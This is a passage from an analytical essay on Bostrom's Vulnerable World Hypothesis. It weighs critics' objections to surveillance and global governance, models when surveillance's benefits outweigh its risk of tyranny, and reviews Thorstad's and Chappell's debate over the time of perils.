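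A member of Bostrom's staff, giving a personal view, noted in a comment on Brewer's post that *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* calls for surveillance and global governance together. Bostrom writes in its conclusion that general stabilization "would require that both of these governance gaps be eliminated", but his Aeon essay with van der Merwe refers to preventive policing "and/or" global governance. The two statements are compatible because a single vulnerability might need only one remedy, while protection against the whole range of vulnerabilities would need both.

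This partly answers another of Brewer's objections. She argues that surveillance fails unless it is global, because attackers can move to a country that doesn't watch its citizens or trigger a catastrophe from a distance. States that did watch their citizens might share what they learned with other states, but she expects the benefit to be small. Effective global governance would solve this problem by making every state take part.

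Brewer observes that central control might restrain repressive governments but would concentrate power further. It would also make abuse harder to escape. People can flee a national tyranny, and rival states can oppose it, but neither would be possible under a global one.

Tabarrok's main complaint is that Bostrom confuses the power to solve a problem with the will to solve it. He is responding to Bostrom's remark that effective global governance would make the solution to some conflicts between states "trivial". Tabarrok's comparison is farm subsidies, which economists have known for centuries are wasteful. Almost every country still has them because they benefit a small, politically active group.

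A commenter replied that a solution can be trivial and still go unused, and that the word "effective" may already imply governance with the right aims. If so, Bostrom's claim is true but assumes the hardest part. Farm subsidies are an imperfect comparison, since most voters barely notice what they pay for them but would notice a threat to their cities. Still, Bostrom's own Cold War example shows that even great fear may produce only limited agreement.

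Establishing a global authority would also be difficult because submitting to it would affect every state's vital security interests. Without global governance, states would have to solve a problem of the kind it is meant to solve, or one state would have to impose it on the rest.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to the whole approach. They argue that scholars of existential risk treat security as a mere instrument and want to secure humanity against an ever wider range of things, including scientific research and the spread of knowledge. They call the VWH the most dramatic sign so far that this leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing". This is a fair warning about a habit of thought, but it doesn't address what to do if a black ball turns up, which critics who reject Bostrom's remedy still need to answer.

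### Watching materials instead of people

Several people have proposed less drastic measures than the panopticon. In a 2018 essay, "Surveil things, not people", the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that if a weapon needs rare materials or special equipment, inspectors can track those and leave most people alone. Brewer suggests something similar and thinks this approach has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. She would also consider screening people with access to dangerous knowledge, much as intelligence agencies screen applicants, and monitoring the internet where a weapon is purely digital.

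These measures suit a Type-1 vulnerability with a bottleneck, such as a pathogen that takes unusual supplies to make. They fail in Bostrom's standard example, where every household has the ingredients and people who never passed screening could rediscover the secret.

A different approach is to keep surveillance broad but restrict what the watchers learn. For instance, police may want to know which phones were near several crimes that the same person probably committed. They would normally collect a list of every number that used the masts near each crime, and most of those numbers belong to people who had nothing to do with the crimes. Brewer describes a method by Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford that compares the lists in encrypted form, so that numbers that don't match can stay private. Airport scanners do something similar without cryptography, since staff open only the bags that the scanner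 flags. Brewer cites such cases to show that more security need not mean less privacy.

Nielsen's notes on Bostrom's paper sketch a more ambitious version, "provably beneficial surveillance", as a possible way to align the institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technological development. In his 2018 talk *The future of surveillance*, Ben Garfinkel also looked for ways to gain more from surveillance without adding to its drawbacks. But he accepted that if anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials, stopping them would probably take "some very pervasive form of surveillance".

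Privacy-preserving methods could make that surveillance less intrusive for innocent people, but a machine would still have to observe what everyone does with their hands at home. These methods also protect people only as long as nobody changes what the system searches for. A government that could switch the search from people building bombs to people planning protests would have as much power as it would without these methods, so the right to change the search would have to belong to someone the government does not control.

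None of these narrower measures would prevent a safe first strike, because the danger there comes from states that already own the weapons. Tracking fuel would help in the "worse global warming" case, but only if some authority could make every country cut its emissions. Monitoring would not help with Type-0 vulnerabilities, since the scientists who run the fatal experiment have nothing to hide. The response that links totalitarianism to the residual also proposes mapping the space of possible technologies in advance, which might reveal some of these dangers but would depend on calculations like the ones that went wrong before the Castle Bravo test.

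## How probable must the danger be to justify the remedy?

Bostrom offers a pro tanto reason, which commits him only to the claim that people who take the VWH into account should judge stronger surveillance and global governance more favourably than they otherwise would.

### A conditional argument and its readers

Some readers think he goes further and recommends them. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call extreme policing and widespread surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution" and find "clear policy recommendations" in both his paper and the Aeon essay. They fear that aspiring autocrats could use such ideas to subvert democracy.

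When the two announced their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called their treatment of Bostrom very uncharitable. The reader said that Bostrom presents the VWH as a hypothesis and discusses the risks of surveillance himself. The critics' side replied that his intentions didn't matter. They were asking whether his ideas could be used to justify extreme actions, which depends on who reads him and what they take away. He had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top. The Aeon essay ends with a call for anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilize civilization. The critics' side added that "turnkey totalitarianism" was the centrepiece of his interviews with Sam Harris and at TED, and that nobody presented it as one hypothetical answer to a thought experiment.

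The reader is right about the text. Bostrom leaves the overall balance open, so surveillance can't be his preferred solution. Cremer and Kemp also apply his statement about the need for worldwide surveillance to black balls in general, although it covers only those that let individuals kill on a huge scale. They don't mention the next item in the box, which proposes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine.

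The critics have a better case about the paper's audience. Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", partly because people already know them well. Philosophers normally divide the work this way, but an official who reads the paper for advice gets mainly one side. Bostrom comes close to weighing the two sides once, when he writes that the protection might be worth it even if a surveillance project increased the risk of totalitarianism on balance. But he doesn't say how large an increase would be acceptable, or how probable the VWH would have to be.

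### A threshold for the probability

A simple comparison shows when the danger would justify surveillance. Let *p* be the probability that the VWH is true, *s* the share of the resulting catastrophes that a surveillance regime would prevent, and *c* the probability that the regime brings a lasting tyranny that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose that the catastrophe and the tyranny are equally bad and that surveillance has no other drawbacks. The regime then prevents a catastrophe with probability *p* × *s* and causes a tyranny with probability *c*, so it is justified only if *p* × *s* is greater than *c*.

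If *s* is 50 per cent and *c* is 3 per cent, the threshold for *p* is 6 per cent. At a *p* of 10 per cent, the regime has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 3 per cent chance of causing a tyranny, so it is worth having. At a *p* of 1 per cent, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and still a 3 per cent chance of causing a tyranny, so it creates six times as much danger as it removes. Bostrom says that the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability of the VWH, but this is true only of the benefit, because a tyrant could use the cameras just as well in a world without black balls.

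The threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the regime prevents only a tenth of the catastrophes, *p* must exceed 30 per cent. If lasting tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe, which is plausible where the catastrophe kills 15 per cent of humanity and the survivors recover, *p* must exceed 12 per cent. If the catastrophe is extinction and is ten times as bad as tyranny, the threshold falls to 0.6 per cent, so even a *p* of 1 per cent is enough.

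Bostrom argues that *c* could be small or even negative, because a well-intentioned surveillance project started in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise rush through in a crisis. Cremer and Kemp give reasons to expect the opposite. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, and a study of natural disasters found more deaths where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity. They also see little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, which is relevant to *s*. However, those programmes were much less intrusive than Bostrom's panopticon, so their record is weak evidence of what it could do.

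The value of *s* should also exclude any catastrophe that a milder measure would have prevented. Cremer and Kemp think states can stop dangerous technologies more often than Bostrom supposes. They cite weather modification, which the United States used as a weapon in Vietnam. A 1976 convention seems to have largely ended military research on it. If bans and similar measures would prevent 40 per cent of the catastrophes, and surveillance would prevent half of the rest, *s* is 30 per cent and the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

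The relevant *p* also depends on how long the regime lasts, because the VWH sets no date for the danger. Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, which suggests a *p* well above 6 per cent. But someone could give the hypothesis a 30 per cent probability and think the black ball equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten centuries. For a regime that lasted one century, the relevant *p* would then be only 3 per cent. For one that lasted all ten, it would be the full 30 per cent, but the regime would also have ten centuries in which to become a tyranny.

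### What temporary protection is worth

How long protection lasts is also central to Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2023). Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because so many people could live in the future. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that we should maximize expected value. He starts from a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value.

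Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, this comes to 4*v*. At 1 per cent, it comes to 99*v*.

If people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, for a total of *v*/*r*. The expected gain is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. Even if people eliminated all of this century's risk, they would gain only the value of one century. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth no more than halving a risk of 2 per cent, because people who survive in the more dangerous world can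 expect a much shorter future.

This limit does not apply to a permanent reduction in risk. If the risk falls from 20 to 1 per cent in every century, the expected value of the future rises by 95*v*, from 4*v* to 99*v*. Thorstad doubts that anyone can achieve this. He finds it plausible that new international institutions could reduce risk for several centuries, but not that they or their successors will still exist in millions of years.

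Thorstad does not apply the model to Bostrom's proposal, but the same reasoning covers a surveillance regime. If the regime eliminated the risk of extinction for three centuries and then collapsed, leaving the old risk in place, it would be worth 3*v*. That is a lot by ordinary standards, since *v* is the value of everybody's life for a hundred years. Thorstad allows that some ways of reducing risk may be justified by their benefits to people alive today. A government could defend temporary surveillance on those grounds, particularly against devastation at the VWH's threshold, which falls short of extinction. But it could not defend the surveillance by pointing to a vast future unless the danger stayed low afterward or the surveillance never ended.

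A permanent regime would also bring a permanent risk of tyranny. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it reduces the risk of extinction from 20 to 1 per cent per century but adds a 3 per cent chance per century of an irreversible tyranny in which life has no value. The total risk is then about 4 per cent per century, and the expected future is about 24*v*, six times the 4*v* expected without surveillance. But if the risk of extinction without surveillance is only 2 per cent, the expected future without the regime is 49*v*, and the regime would cut that by about half. Thorstad's doubts about the level of risk therefore matter here, because in a fairly safe world the regime could easily be the greatest danger.

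### The time of perils

The "time of perils" is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the coming period. Thorstad thinks this is the best way to defend both a high estimate of present risk and the astronomical value of reducing it. He calculates what it would be worth to remove a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20 per cent per century during the perilous period:

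| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | Peril lasts 10 centuries | Peril lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth 0.1*v*. The large values therefore require a short period of peril followed by a very safe world.

Bostrom's paper allows for such a period. He writes that a vulnerability can close, for instance when someone invents an affordable defence against the weapon. In that case, surveillance would be needed only temporarily. If no defence is possible, he says, the world becomes permanently vulnerable. Surveillance alone would then have to end the time of perils and keep working for as long as anyone wanted to be safe.

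Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds them all inconclusive:

- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad replies that they say little about why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk so far.
- **Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology and not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.
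- **Space settlement.** Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the risk that Ord estimates. Thorstad doubts that a few settlers on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague that had already killed everyone on Earth.

Thorstad also discusses political unity, which is closer to Bostrom's remedy. He estimates that if large nations, each with at least 5 per cent of humanity, merged into a single actor, existential risk would matter at most twenty times as much to that actor as to each nation, which is far too little to end the time of perils. This is a weak objection to global governance as Bostrom conceives it, because a world authority could stop states from attacking each other even if it cared no more about humanity than they do. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence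 might put civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. The paper therefore doesn't refute the idea nearest to Bostrom's singleton.

### Whether a small probability is enough

Several critics reply that the time of perils need not be likely. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) starts from Ord and colleagues' observation that when an argument yields a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is mistaken may be much larger than that probability. He concludes that we should calculate the value of the future by averaging over all credible models rather than using only the one that seems best, and that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes can dominate the average.

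By Thorstad's own figures, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* if the risk stays at 20 per cent, and 160*v* in the best case in the table. For someone who gives the first case a probability of 99 per cent and the second 1 per cent, the average is about 1.7*v*, or seventeen times the value in the model they almost fully believe. So showing that the time of perils is probably false is not enough to refute the astronomical value of reducing risk. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar objection in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He argues that Thorstad is right only if there is almost no chance of ever getting the risk down to almost nothing, and that this is hard to justify.

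Thorstad answered in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. In this gambit, someone whose claim is criticized as implausible and poorly supported gives it a modest probability anyway, without much new evidence, and then argues that a modest probability is enough. Thorstad compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. The standard objection is that we can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad similarly imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most specific claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because they exclude one another.

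He adds that the time of perils combines several strong claims: the risk must be startlingly high now, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more. He doesn't find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1 per cent, or even near 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, the best case in the table would add a negligible 0.0016*v* in the example above. Anyone who argues this way from several uncertain claims also has to multiply their probabilities, and three claims at 1 per cent each leave one chance in a million.

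Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said his 1 per cent was an illustration, and his point was about how to reason under uncertainty. He also rejected the idea that only one side has to argue for its probabilities, because people start with different views of what is implausible and Thorstad can't treat his own as the default. Another commenter, David Mathers, thought the carols were a poor comparison, since most people don't want humanity to die out and may keep working to make it safer, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols.

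Thorstad said he gives no probabilities of his own in academic papers because his arguments there don't support any particular figure, so referees would make him remove it. He added that his readers start from very different views and dislike being told what to think, so he calls an argument "inconclusive" and lets them decide how far it falls short. Chappell replied that he had never asked for Thorstad's personal figure. He wanted the paper to make clear that the important question is whether the probability is negligible, not whether the hypothesis is likely to be true.

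Chappell is right about the logic, and Thorstad's reasons for reticence don't rebut his argument. But Thorstad is right that someone has to defend a probability before anyone can act on it. Neither of them is discussing surveillance, where this matters even more. Chappell makes an exception for cases in which an opposite possibility with equally high stakes cancels out the first. Permanent tyranny is a serious enough possibility to do that, unlike the time of carols, and Bostrom himself regards it as an existential catastrophe. Chappell notes that people sensibly insure their homes against fires they don't expect, but insurance doesn't make a fire more likely, whereas surveillance could make permanent tyranny more likely. If we must take seriously a small chance that surveillance saves civilization, we must also take seriously a small chance that it ruins it.

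Thorstad's objection is weaker against the VWH than against the time of perils, because many different inventions could make the VWH true. But the case for surveillance depends on four conditions: a black ball must arrive while the regime exists, it must be of a kind that surveillance can stop, less drastic defences must fail, and the regime must then work. If each of these has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the regime has about a 6 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, twice the 3 per cent chance of tyranny in the earlier example. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the figure is about 2.6 per cent and the regime does more harm than good.
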